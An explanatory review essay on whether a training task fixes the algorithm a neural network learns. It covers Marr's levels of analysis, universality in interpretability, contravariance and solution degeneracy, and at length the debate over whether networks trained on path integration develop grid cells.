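# Does the training task determine the algorithm a neural network learns?

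## What it would mean for a task to determine the algorithm

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights in a long series of small corrections until the outputs are right, and nobody writes down the steps the network uses to produce them. If we train a hundred networks on the same task and they all end up equally good at it, do they compute the answer in the same way?

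Neuroscientists train networks on tasks that animals also perform, such as recognising objects, and compare the networks' internal activity with brain recordings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability analyse trained networks, especially language models, to find out how they work. People in both fields make convergence claims, which are claims that separately trained or evolved systems arrive at the same internal solution. Whether such a claim is true depends a good deal on what "the same" means and on what the systems had in common besides the task.

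### What goes into a training run

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a walker in fog might do by counting paces and turns. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to do it. At each time step the network receives a direction and a speed, and its output should be its current position. The networks are recurrent: the activity of the units at one moment feeds back into the units at the next, which is what gives the network a memory. The rule is

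h(t) = tanh( W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b )

where h(t) is the list of activities of 128 units at time t, x(t) is the input, W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. A last set of weights turns h(t) into an estimated position.

Training begins with random weights. A program runs the network on some example paths, measures how far the outputs are from the true positions, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with more examples. Huang and colleagues stopped each run soon after the error fell below a fixed threshold, so the networks they compared were about equally accurate.

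The task is only one of the choices in this recipe.

| Ingredient | What it settles | In these path-integration networks |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which output is correct for which input | Movements in, position out |
| Target code | The format in which the network must report its answer | Coordinates |
| Loss | The formula that turns errors into one number for training to reduce | Mean squared error |
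| Architecture | The kind and number of units, and how they connect | 128 recurrent units |
| Regularisation | Any extra pressure on the solution, such as a penalty on large weights | No weight penalty in the basic runs |
| Data | The examples | Paths from random starting points in a bounded arena |
| Seed | The number that fixes a run's random choices, above all the starting weights | 50 different starts |

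The target code is the easiest of these to overlook. A researcher can train the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells (neurons in the hippocampus that fire at one or a few places) instead of coordinates. The task is still path integration, but this target pushes the network towards a particular kind of map. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, report that networks trained on path integration almost never develop units resembling grid cells (neurons that fire at positions arranged in a lattice) unless the researcher picks a target code that produces them.

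If a hundred runs that differ only in their seeds learn the same algorithm, the cause may be the task, or it may be the target code or the architecture, which all the runs also share. To tell these apart, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change the others.

### Four things that two networks can share

Most of the vocabulary for comparing solutions goes back to the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1982) held that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The top level is the computational theory, which covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level is the representation of the inputs and outputs, together with the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs. The bottom level is the hardware.

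For the cash register, the task determines the operation at the top level. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer sorts them into piles and pays for each pile separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. But they don't determine the steps used to add, and Marr stressed that there is a wide choice at every level.

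Suppose two machines add 47 and 38. The first works from right to left, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5, carrying 1, and then adding the tens to get 85. The second starts at 47 and counts up 38 times. Both use decimal digits and give the right answer for every pair of numbers, so they share their behaviour and number format but follow different algorithms. A child who adds by carrying with pencil and paper follows the same algorithm as the first machine, as Marr remarked of children and cash registers, even though the two are physically very different.

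For neural networks, it helps to split Marr's middle level into representation and algorithm. We can then compare two networks on four things: behaviour (the outputs), representation (what the internal activity encodes, and in what format), algorithm (the steps), and wiring (which units connect to which, and how strongly). Two networks that match on one of these can still differ on the next.

A machine's errors and speed can still reveal its algorithm. A machine that drops a carry answers 75, while one that miscounts answers 84 or 86, and the counting machine slows down as the second number grows. Two algorithms that are equally good at a task are always equally good on some range of inputs, and Marr argued that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Huang and colleagues used the same idea when they ran their trained path-integration networks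 on trials twice as long as any in training.

The designer of a cash register picks an algorithm and then builds it, but a trained network has only its weights, and its "algorithm" is a description that researchers extract from them afterwards. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so an explanation of how such a system works may involve both levels.

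Marr thought that the problem fixes what to compute, but that the algorithm also depends on the available machinery. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory would compute it with a serial procedure, the Fast Fourier Transform, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates would compute it optically, in parallel.

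Interpretability researchers have their own terms for how much agreement to expect. They speak of features, properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activity, and of circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, separated two hypotheses. Strong universality is the claim that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they share a general principle of solution while the details vary from one network to the next. (Their own experiments, on small networks that learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups, favoured the weak version.)

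The difference matters in practice because researchers can analyze only a few networks by hand. If strong universality holds, they may assume that a mechanism found in one model exists in another, but if only weak universality holds, they need to examine each model separately. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, adds that "the same circuit" can mean several things, since two circuits can perform the same function but sit at different depths or form at different points in training.

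### From task to solution, and back again

Convergence claims support two different inferences. The forward inference is that a network trained on a given task will develop a particular internal structure. The reverse inference is that if a network trained on some task resembles a part of the brain, evolution or learning must have optimised that part for the same task. Schaeffer and colleagues identify these two, predicting neural phenomena and revealing what the brain optimises, as the central claims that researchers make for deep-learning models of brain circuits. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) considers building on the reverse inference by using task-trained networks to work out which objectives lead to the representations found in brains, and then transferring those objectives to AI systems.

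The reverse inference also requires that networks trained on other tasks be much less likely to show the same resemblance. Suppose nine in ten networks trained for path integration come to resemble some brain area. If eight in ten networks trained on something else resemble it too, the resemblance is very weak evidence about what that area is for. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, so even a structure that the task rarely produces can be informative. If only one path-integration network in ten shows the structure, but hardly any other network does, then finding it in a brain is strong evidence that the brain does path integration. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise the habit of drawing conclusions about what the brain does from a model's performance or its likeness to brain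 activity.

Defenders of the method know about the missing premise and think they can supply it. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, borrow an example from the philosopher Ronald Giere, the X-ray photographs that supported the proposed structure of DNA. The photographs were good evidence because the proposed structure would very probably produce that pattern of spots, and a very different structure very probably would not. Cao and Yamins argue that predicting the responses of neurons in the visual cortex is similarly hard, because there are vastly more ways to get it wrong than right. They point to controls that did worse, including untrained networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area. Those controls rule out some rival explanations, but they cannot show how well a capable network trained for a different purpose would do.

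### The case for convergence

Cao and Yamins also give a reason to expect separately trained systems to converge. Their contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the fewer and less scattered its solutions are. In a thought experiment, they compare sorting real photographs into a thousand categories with telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Almost any network can learn to tell the shapes apart, in almost any way. Far fewer can sort the photographs, so two that succeed are more likely to resemble each other and a primate's visual system, which also succeeds.

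Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so A cannot have more solutions than B. They call this principle a tautology, and they do not claim that any task has a unique solution. They also allow that a brain structure may owe its form to ancestry or accident, in which case a network trained on the task will reveal little about it. They use the principle mostly to give advice. Experimenters like to reduce a task to its simplest version, and Cao and Yamins think this backfires because the simple version has many unrelated solutions.

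The tautology that a harder task has fewer solutions does not imply the convergence claim, because the remaining solutions need not be more alike. Suppose solutions are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and a harder task eliminates everything between 1 and 9. This removes four fifths of the solutions but raises the average distance between two randomly chosen ones from about 3.3 to about 4.7. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that a few very different solutions are more degenerate than many nearly identical ones, and that only measurement can show which a hard task leaves.

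In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to close the gap with theorems. They compare networks layer by layer, a layer being a bank of units that feeds the next bank. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear formula converts the activity of one into the activity of the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units pair off, apart from differences of scale. Weak alignment both before and after a layer of ReLUs implies strong alignment, even though weak alignment seems far easier to achieve, since a combination of many units can stand in for one. A ReLU is a common kind of unit that outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive input through unchanged, so its response has a kink at zero. Linear combinations can't remove these kinks, so the kinks in the two networks have to fall in the same places, which means the units have to correspond.

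By the theorem, the matched fraction of a layer's units is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of units whose kinks any network of that design needs to solve the task. If a task requires 90 units out of 100, at least 90 percent of the layer's units match. Yamins and Nayebi use m as their measure of the task's difficulty. A companion theorem assumes a match only at the final layer and extends it backwards through the network.

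From this, Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. "Minimal" means, roughly, that no unit duplicates the work of others. The backward argument also requires that training avoid a thin set of exceptional weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi say that both assumptions still need testing. The theorems also compare networks with the same type of unit and corresponding layers, so the networks already share some of their architecture.

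### The case against: many solutions to one task

The evidence on the other side comes from training many networks and comparing their solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions. This is called solution degeneracy, meaning that several internal solutions perform a task equally well. The word "degeneracy" comes from biology, where structurally different circuits can do the same job, and does not imply decay. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures under one task and one loss, and compares this to degeneracy in biology.

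Huang and colleagues tested contravariance with 3,400 recurrent networks and four tasks. They made the tasks harder by adding independent input and output channels, lengthening the memory delay, or requiring a second answer. (The added channels fit Cao and Yamins's definition well, since a network that can handle three channels can also handle one.) As the tasks got harder, the networks' patterns of activity over time grew more alike, as the principle predicts. Their weights grew less alike, which is the opposite of what the principle would predict if it applied to weights. In a later summary of the work, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that this may happen because a hard task forces the weights to move further from their random starting values, and different runs move them to different places.

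The same experiments showed that the amount of agreement depends on more than the task. Larger networks were more alike in activity and in weights, as were networks trained with a penalty that favours sparse connections. Huang and Rajan therefore present network size and regularisation as controls that researchers can increase to get similar solutions or decrease to get varied ones.

Even when every ordinary training run finds the same solution, the task may permit others that standard training misses. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to look for them. The method is to train one network, then train a second with a penalty whenever a linear formula can predict its activity from that of the first, then a third with a penalty for resembling either, and so on. On every task tested, this produced networks that worked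 differently. The usual solutions held a memory by settling into a stable state, while the new ones held it in patterns of activity that kept changing. Some of the new solutions did better than the usual ones under difficult conditions outside the training range.

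## Grid cells: the emergence claims and the test on 11,000 networks

Critics trained more than 11,000 networks to test the claim that path integration gives rise to grid cells.

A grid cell is a neuron in the medial entorhinal cortex, an area that sends its output to the hippocampus. If an experimenter marks on a floor plan every place where one such cell fires as a rat wanders around a box, the marks form clusters at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the floor. The pattern does not depend on the rat's speed or direction. Cells in the same grid module share a spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Experimenters have found grid cells in mice, rats and bats, and in monkeys they have found similar cells that respond to where the animal is looking.

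Nothing on the floor of the box repeats at regular intervals, so the lattice must come from the brain. Many theorists suspect that it serves path integration, and they have hand-built networks that use grid cells to path-integrate. In these networks, each unit excites its near neighbours on a sheet and inhibits units further away, so the activity settles into a regular pattern of bumps. Such a model shows that grid cells could support path integration, but it can't show that path integration requires them, because the designer wired the pattern in. Training a network on path integration and looking at what develops seemed to avoid this problem.

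### How to find a grid cell in a network

The studies all use much the same set-up. A network receives a simulated animal's movements and outputs the animal's position, usually in a square room 2.2 metres on a side. After training, the researchers run the network on long paths that cover the whole floor, divide the floor into small squares, and compute each unit's average activity in each square. This gives a rate map, the counterpart of the experimenter's floor plan.

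To judge a rate map, researchers use the grid score, a number for how closely the map shows sixfold symmetry. A program slides a copy of the map over the original and records how well the two agree at every shift. For a triangular lattice, the resulting picture has a central peak with six others around it. Turning this picture by 60 or 120 degrees leaves it unchanged, while turning it by 30, 90 or 150 degrees puts peaks where there were troughs. If c(θ) is the correlation between the picture and a copy turned by θ, then

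grid score = min[ c(60°), c(120°) ] − max[ c(30°), c(90°), c(150°) ]

A similar score built around 90-degree turns picks out square lattices.

Researchers choose the score above which a unit counts as a grid cell, and their choice greatly affects the count. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a trained network with 58 grid-like units at a threshold of 0.3 and 542 at a threshold of 0.1. The count also varies by chance. Over ten runs that differed only in seed, the 0.3 threshold gave 30 grid-like units on average, with a standard deviation of 19.

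The grid score also needs a null baseline. Smooth random maps consist of blobs of roughly equal size, and in a few maps the blobs will form a roughly hexagonal pattern by chance. Among several hundred such maps, some of those with the highest grid scores will therefore resemble grid cells. The usual baseline is the distribution of grid scores for low-pass filtered noise, which is made by mixing waves of random strength and leaving out all the short ones. A population of units has to score higher than this baseline before its highest-scoring units count as evidence of grid cells.

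### The emergence claims

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to output an animal's x- and y-coordinates. Some units developed several firing fields arranged on a regular lattice. Others fired along a wall, in parallel bands, or in irregular but stable patches. All of these types have counterparts in the entorhinal cortex. The wall units appeared early in training and the grid-like ones late, the same order in which their counterparts appear in young rats. Cueva and Wei took these results as strong evidence that the entorhinal cortex may provide an efficient code for the animal's position.

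The match with real grid cells was loose in some respects. The lattice depended on the shape of the room. It was rectangular in square rooms and closer to triangular in triangular or hexagonal ones, whereas real grid cells form triangular lattices even in square rooms. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have usually seen rooms of other shapes, and wondered whether rats raised in a single square room would develop square grids. The networks' lattices also had few repeats and only one spatial scale.

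Cueva and Wei acknowledged that the task alone was not enough. Grid-like units appeared only if they added random noise to the network, set the speed input to zero for much of the time so that the network had to hold its estimate, and penalised high activity, which they called a metabolic cost. They also noted that Kanitscheider and Fiete had earlier trained recurrent networks on navigation and reported no grid-like patterns.

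In the same year Banino and colleagues (2018), most of them at DeepMind, published *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Their more elaborate network fed velocities into an LSTM (a recurrent design with built-in memory cells). The LSTM fed a layer of ordinary units, which in turn fed outputs that had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that encode head direction. The grid-like units appeared in the ordinary layer, where a technique called dropout silenced a random half of the units at each training step. Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

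A third group rebuilt these models and tried to explain them, first in Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), and then at greater length in Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. The 2023 paper reports that the units in the DeepMind network did not have higher grid scores than low-pass filtered noise. When the simulated animal left the training area through a gap in the wall, most units also stayed fixed at the activity they had at the boundary, whereas biological grid cells keep firing in a regular pattern.

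Sorscher and colleagues then trained a plain recurrent network of 4,096 units and reported that two simple changes fixed both problems. They replaced the tanh units, which can have negative activity, with ReLUs, whose activity can't fall below zero, just like a neuron's firing rate. Many units then developed very regular hexagonal maps. They also added a small penalty on the recurrent weights, which made the network work beyond the walls. They summarized the result in the article's highlights: "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells".

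That line leaves out the target code, the simulated place-cell activity that the network had to reproduce. Each place cell had a centre-surround shape, meaning it was active around one spot and had negative activity in a ring around it. In both papers, Sorscher and colleagues showed how much this shape matters by training three very different architectures on several targets. When the place fields were broad Gaussian bumps without a surround, all three architectures learned square lattices. When the fields had a surround, they all learned irregular, roughly periodic blotches, and when the units' activity also had to be nonnegative, they all learned hexagons.

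One of the three architectures, a single-layer network modelled on work by Dordek and colleagues (2016), did no path integration. It received the activity of the place cells directly, with no velocity input, but it learned the same patterns as the other two.

### Why a centre-surround target leads to hexagons

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues accounts for all of this by leaving the task aside and looking only at the last step, in which the network's units have to produce the target. Take a single unit and write g(x) for its activity at location x. The output weights scale this map up or down to help build the maps of the place cells, p₁(x), p₂(x) and so on. If the weights are always the best ones for the given g, then the error is smallest when g solves this problem:

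maximise gᵀ C g, subject to gᵀ g = 1, where C(x, x′) = p₁(x) p₁(x′) + p₂(x) p₂(x′) + …

The matrix C measures how similar the target activity is at any two locations. The condition gᵀg = 1 fixes the unit's total squared activity, because otherwise increasing the activity would always improve the objective. A good map therefore has similar values at locations where the target activity is similar, and opposite values where it is opposite.

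Suppose that the place cells cover the floor evenly and that their fields all have the same shape. C then depends only on the displacement between two locations, so by standard Fourier analysis the best maps are plane waves, which look like parallel stripes of high and low activity. The value of a wave with spatial frequency k is |p̂(k)|², the power of that frequency in the shape of a single place field. Here k is 2π divided by the distance from one stripe of high activity to the next.

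So the shape of the place field determines which stripes work best for the network. A Gaussian bump has the most power at zero frequency, which corresponds to uniform activity, and less at higher frequencies. The next best patterns after uniform activity are the longest waves that fit into the room. In a square room these run parallel to the walls and together form a square lattice. If the place field has a surround, its negative part cancels the uniform component and the very long waves, so the power peaks at some frequency k*. Since the field is round, stripes of this frequency are equally good in every direction. If we draw each wave as an arrow that points across its stripes and whose length is the wave's frequency k, the best waves form a ring of radius k*. All mixtures of waves from the ring are equally good, which is why networks without further constraints learned irregular blotches.

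Sorscher and colleagues show that penalising negative values of g favours some mixtures of waves over others. They expand the penalty as a power series. The first terms do not favour any particular mixture, but the cubic term favours triples of waves whose arrows add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle, so the stripes cross at 60 degrees and the three sets of stripes make a hexagonal lattice.

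Three waves avoid negative values better than two. Two perpendicular waves of height 1 add up to values between −2 and 2, so the square lattice they form goes as far below zero as above it. Three waves at 60 degrees, lined up so that their crests meet, add up to values between −1.5 and 3. The resulting hexagonal map has tall peaks and shallow troughs, so cutting off the troughs changes it little. Sorscher and colleagues note that any other constraint has the same effect if it treats positive and negative activity differently enough to produce a cubic term.

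Velocity appears nowhere in this derivation, and neither does memory.

### The spacing follows from the target

An illustration with specific widths makes the role of the target concrete. Let the place field be a narrow Gaussian of width σE minus a wide one of width σI, and let the two have the same integral, so that the excitation and inhibition cancel overall. Its Fourier transform is, up to a constant,

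p̂(k) = exp(−σE² k² / 2) − exp(−σI² k² / 2)

This is zero at k = 0, rises, and falls again. Setting the derivative to zero gives the position of the peak:

k² = 2 ln(σI² / σE²) / (σI² − σE²)

For widths of 12 and 24 cm, k² is 2 ln 4 / 432, or about 0.0064 per square centimetre, so k is about 0.080 per centimetre. The stripes are therefore 2π/k, or about 78 cm, apart. In a hexagonal lattice made of three such waves, neighbouring peaks are 2/√3 times as far apart, or about 91 cm.

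In a simulation, the walls will shift this figure somewhat, because a 2.2-metre room holds fewer than three such waves. But in the formula, the two widths control the spacing. Doubling both doubles the spacing, and halving both gives a lattice of about 45 cm. A researcher who picks the widths also picks the spacing, so the spacing in the trained network can't serve as a prediction about the brain.

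### The test on 11,000 networks

Schaeffer and colleagues asked in 2022 how often a network that learns path integration also develops grid cells. They varied the type of recurrent unit, the activation function, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), dropout, the weight penalty, the starting weights and the seed, and they compared five target codes. Trying every combination was impractical, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids in earlier papers, which made the search more likely to find grids.

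Their criteria were generous too. A network counted as a successful path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above the threshold, which was 0.8 in the main comparison. Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one such unit.

Whether networks developed grid cells depended on the target code. Networks trained to output x- and y-coordinates, a distance and an angle, or Gaussian place fields developed none. Some units in the Gaussian networks had high grid scores, but their maps showed triangular symmetry without a repeating pattern, and the score is known to rate such maps too highly. Lattices of any kind appeared only with a particular centre-surround target, called a difference of softmaxes.

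Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids in networks trained with ordinary methods to output coordinates. This does not quite refute Cueva and Wei, whose networks also output coordinates. The settings that Schaeffer and colleagues list include dropout and a penalty on weights, but not the injected noise and the penalty on activity that Cueva and Wei had found necessary. Cueva and Wei had themselves said much the same about coordinates with ordinary training. Sorscher and colleagues also leave a gap in their explanation of Cueva and Wei's square lattices, because they reproduced those lattices in networks that had to output Gaussian place fields instead of coordinates.

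Whether grids appear depends on the use of a difference of softmaxes. A softmax, as used here, divides each place cell's Gaussian by the sum of the Gaussians of all the place cells, so the activities always add up to one. Subtracting a wide version from a narrow one therefore gives values that add up to zero, as in the illustration above. Schaeffer and colleagues read the code behind the 2019 theory paper and two related ones and found that it computed this function, while the papers described a plain difference of two Gaussians, both of height 1. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the function described in the papers, they got no grids.

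The theory itself explains why. Two Gaussians of equal height cancel exactly at the centre of the field, and everywhere else the wider one is larger, so the target is zero at its centre and negative around it. There is no bump left. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, such a target has about a hundred times as much power at zero frequency as at its best nonzero peak. (The 2023 article by Sorscher and colleagues does give the softmax formula in its methods section.)

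Schaeffer and colleagues then varied the heights of the two Gaussians. For some height ratios, the target's power spectrum has a ring at a frequency that fits into the room, and the theory predicts grids only there. Outside this region no network developed a lattice, as predicted. Inside it, most networks didn't either, and their grid scores were typically no better than those of filtered noise. In a denser search of the region, one of 1,086 runs did as well as the softmax networks, and two more runs with the same settings but different seeds failed. That rate applies only to difference-of-Gaussians targets inside the predicted region, not to the whole sweep. In the successful run, the narrow Gaussian was about 3.57 times as tall as the wide one. If one Gaussian is twice as wide as the other, they cancel overall at a ratio of 4, so the successful target was close to the softmax target.

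Almost every network that did develop grids had only one grid module. Rodents probably have between four and eight, each with its own spacing, and the combination of spacings lets the code cover large areas without ambiguity. The 2019 theory paper had derived a hierarchy of spacings for networks with many units, but the trained networks did not show one. When Schaeffer and colleagues widened the place fields, the spacing of the single module grew too, in line with the formula above. They also tried to imitate several modules by increasing the width in small steps and comparing the spacings of neighbouring peaks, but the ratios were closer to 1 than to the biological ratio of 1.4.

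In a last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues made the training target more realistic. Real place cells have fields of different sizes, many have more than one field, and together they cover borders, landmarks and rewarded spots more densely than the rest of the floor. The researchers kept the settings that worked best for producing grid cells, but gave each simulated place cell several fields, in a range of sizes. The networks located the animal as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared.

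### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and several colleagues replied within months in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). (Two of them, Nayebi and Yamins, later wrote *Contravariance Theory*.) The critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, went through the reply point by point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By their account, the reply treats the criticism as a charge of hidden fine-tuning and argues that the unified theory already contained the results of the sweep, that Gaussian targets do give lattices under suitable settings, and that softmax targets work over a range of widths.

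The argument from theory has some merit. The 2023 article by Sorscher and colleagues claims only that networks tend to develop hexagonal maps if they have to produce fairly narrow centre-surround place fields with little total activity and no negative firing. Failures with coordinate targets, however many, are not evidence against this claim, because it doesn't predict grids for those targets. The proportion of successes in a sweep also means little by itself, since it depends on how many hopeless settings the researchers include. But the runs inside the predicted region do count as evidence against it, because grids mostly failed to appear there.

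Schaeffer and colleagues think the theory's assumptions help explain this. The theory treats each unit's activity as a fixed function of location from the start, but a real recurrent network has to learn such a map during training. It also assumes that the output weights settle much faster than the maps do. Finally, it requires the maps of different units to be orthogonal, which roughly means that no two overlap, but the maps of grid cells within a module overlap heavily. They conclude that the ring of frequencies in the target is necessary but not sufficient for grids in these networks.

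The argument over Gaussian targets matters because a plain bump is easier to defend as a model of a place cell than a bump with a negative ring. The reply came with new code that produced lattices from Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues examined this code and found that it used a more elaborate architecture, much like Banino's, instead of the plain recurrent network of the earlier papers. The lattices were square and appeared in the layer with 50 percent dropout. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, the lattices vanished, but the network path-integrated as well as before. A high learning rate and the Adam optimiser also mattered. This is consistent with the 2023 article by Sorscher and colleagues, whose methods section gives a separate recipe for square grids in the Banino architecture, with Adam and a learning rate a hundred times that of the main experiments.

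Schaeffer and colleagues also trained the plain recurrent network on Gaussian fields with widths from 5 to 50 cm, in steps of 2.5 cm. They tried both ReLUs, for which the theory predicts hexagons, and tanh units, for which it predicts squares. Neither version did better than filtered noise. They also cite independent work by Xu and colleagues (2022), who obtained lattices from Gaussian targets only after adding a further constraint to the loss.

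The reply showed grids for softmax target widths from 11 to 13 cm. In the original sweep, which covered 8 to 20 cm, modest changes in width could make the grids disappear. The networks in that sweep had 1,024 units and those in the reply had 4,096, so Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the sweep with 4,096 units and found the same sensitivity to width.

They also report a result that goes against the theory even where grids appear. According to the theory, nonnegative activity should favour hexagons over squares, but when they switched from tanh units to ReLUs under the best softmax settings, scores for square symmetry rose more than scores for hexagonal symmetry. The same network contained both square and hexagonal units. Too little training can't be the reason, because they trained these networks twenty times longer than those in the 2023 article.

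| Target code | Sorscher and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | No prediction of grids | No lattices |
| Gaussian place fields | Square lattices | None in plain recurrent networks; square ones in a larger design with heavy dropout |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | The function described in the 2019 paper, though the code used softmaxes | No lattices |
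| Difference of Gaussians, heights in the predicted region | Hexagons if activity is nonnegative | One success in 1,086 runs |
| Difference of softmaxes | Hexagons if activity is nonnegative | Hexagons and squares, at some widths |

### Fragile results and a misleading description

This exchange involves two easily confused disputes, one about whether the results are fragile and the other about whether "path integration produces grid cells" was ever a correct description of them.

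The two sides' results on fragility are largely compatible, because a recipe can work reliably at place-field widths between 11 and 13 cm and still fail at other widths between 8 and 20 cm. The methods section of the 2023 article lists widths of 20 cm for the centre and 40 cm for the surround. If that is accurate, at least one success lies at the upper end of the disputed range. Whether a band of a few centimetres is narrow depends on how much place fields vary in real animals, and they vary a lot. Many good results in machine learning also need careful settings, and a recipe that works only in a small range of settings can still be informative if its authors describe that range.

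The second dispute would remain even if the recipe worked every time. Schaeffer and colleagues object that researchers chose a target that favours grids and then presented the grids as a consequence of the task. They say this, not fine-tuning, was always their complaint. The evidence mostly supports them, and some of the best of it comes from their opponents. The single-layer network that Sorscher and colleagues trained developed hexagons without any velocity input, so path integration isn't necessary for grids. Thousands of networks path-integrated without developing grids, so it isn't sufficient either. Among these models, hexagons are associated with the centre-surround target and nonnegative activity, whatever the task.

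Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2023 article. In the discussion, they name centre-surround structure as one of two constraints that the hexagons need, and the journal's short summary of the article calls it essential. They also write that the existence of grid cells does not imply path integration, and cite the Dordek model as the counterexample. But in the highlights and abstract, they write that path integration yields grid cells under "simple biologically plausible constraints" and don't mention that the main constraint is on the format of the answer.

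It is debatable whether that constraint is biologically plausible. Schaeffer and colleagues object that place cells do not show an inhibitory surround in their firing. Sorscher and colleagues interpret the surround as a pattern of connections, in which grid cells excite the place cells for the current position and inhibit those for neighbouring positions. They also say that they use the place-cell target only to search for path-integrating networks, not to model how grid cells develop. That answers the complaint that the training is unrealistic, but it doesn't show that path integration produces the grids, because whether the search finds them still depends on the choice of target.

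None of this shows that grid cells are unrelated to path integration in the brain. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) presents a model that path-integrates without grid cells. It concludes that other spatial cells can do the job too, or that grid cells serve further purposes, and allows that real grid cells may still take part. But the trained networks provide much less evidence for the link than the first descriptions of them suggested. Later papers disagree on how to report these networks. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) states that the connection between grid cells and path integration in the early models has turned out to be weak, and looks to other constraints for an explanation. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* (2025) still takes the models to show that path integration is an important driver of grid cells, though it adds that the results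 often depend on specific settings.

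## Grid cells: which constraints produce them and whether the networks use them

Hexagonal firing is only one of the things that a theory of grid cells has to explain. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review twenty years of attempts and compare each with four facts:

- Each grid cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice.
- The cells in a module all have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and together the shifted lattices cover the whole floor.
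- An animal has several modules, each with its own lattice.
- Besides the pure grid cells there are conjunctive cells, which fire at the points of a lattice but only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

A model can match one of these facts and miss the others. For example, the single-layer network of Sorscher and colleagues developed hexagonal lattices without path integration, but these are rotated relative to one another, while the lattices in a real module share an orientation. Dorrell and Whittington think path integration does explain grid cells if the code must also distinguish positions precisely and satisfy biological constraints, such as non-negative firing rates.

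### Why shifted copies make path integration easy

If each position has its own place cell, path integration is simple, because the active cell and the animal's next step determine which cell should fire next. But the animal then needs a cell for every position it distinguishes.

If each cell is either on or off, N cells with one field each can label N positions, while N cells with several fields each can form up to 2^N patterns. But such a code is hard to update if the fields lie at random. Cell B may have a field north of one of cell A's fields, and cell C may have a field north of another, so the network has to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

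A grid module avoids this problem. Its cells have firing patterns that are shifted copies of one another, so a step north from any of a cell's fields activates the same next cell. Each module can therefore use one simple rule, and the combination of active cells across modules identifies the position.

The standard account of how the brain might do this is the continuous attractor model, which theorists first developed for the sense of direction. In this model, each neuron in a ring has a preferred heading, and the connections between the neurons keep a single bump of activity on the ring. Two more sets of neurons copy the bump. One set is more active when the animal turns left and connects back to the ring slightly to the left, which pushes the bump that way. The other does the same for right turns. Experiments have confirmed that fruit flies have such a circuit.

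Models such as the one in Burak and Fiete's *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) extend the idea to two dimensions. The conjunctive cells now move the activity. Each receives input from pure grid cells with the same lattice and excites pure grid cells whose lattice is shifted slightly in the conjunctive cell's preferred direction. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections between the two cell types in animals, estimated from spike timing, follow this pattern. They regard this as some of the best evidence that grid cells path-integrate.

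### A good code for position alone

Efficient-coding theories leave out the updating and derive the population activity that represents position most accurately within some biological limits. Write g(x) for the list of the cells' activities at position x. One natural goal is to make g(x) and g(x′) overlap when x and x′ are close together and differ when they are far apart. Sengupta and colleagues proved that with nonnegative activity and unlimited neurons, the best code consists of place cells. Intuitively, when activity can't be negative, the smallest possible overlap between two patterns is zero, which occurs only if no cell fires at both positions.

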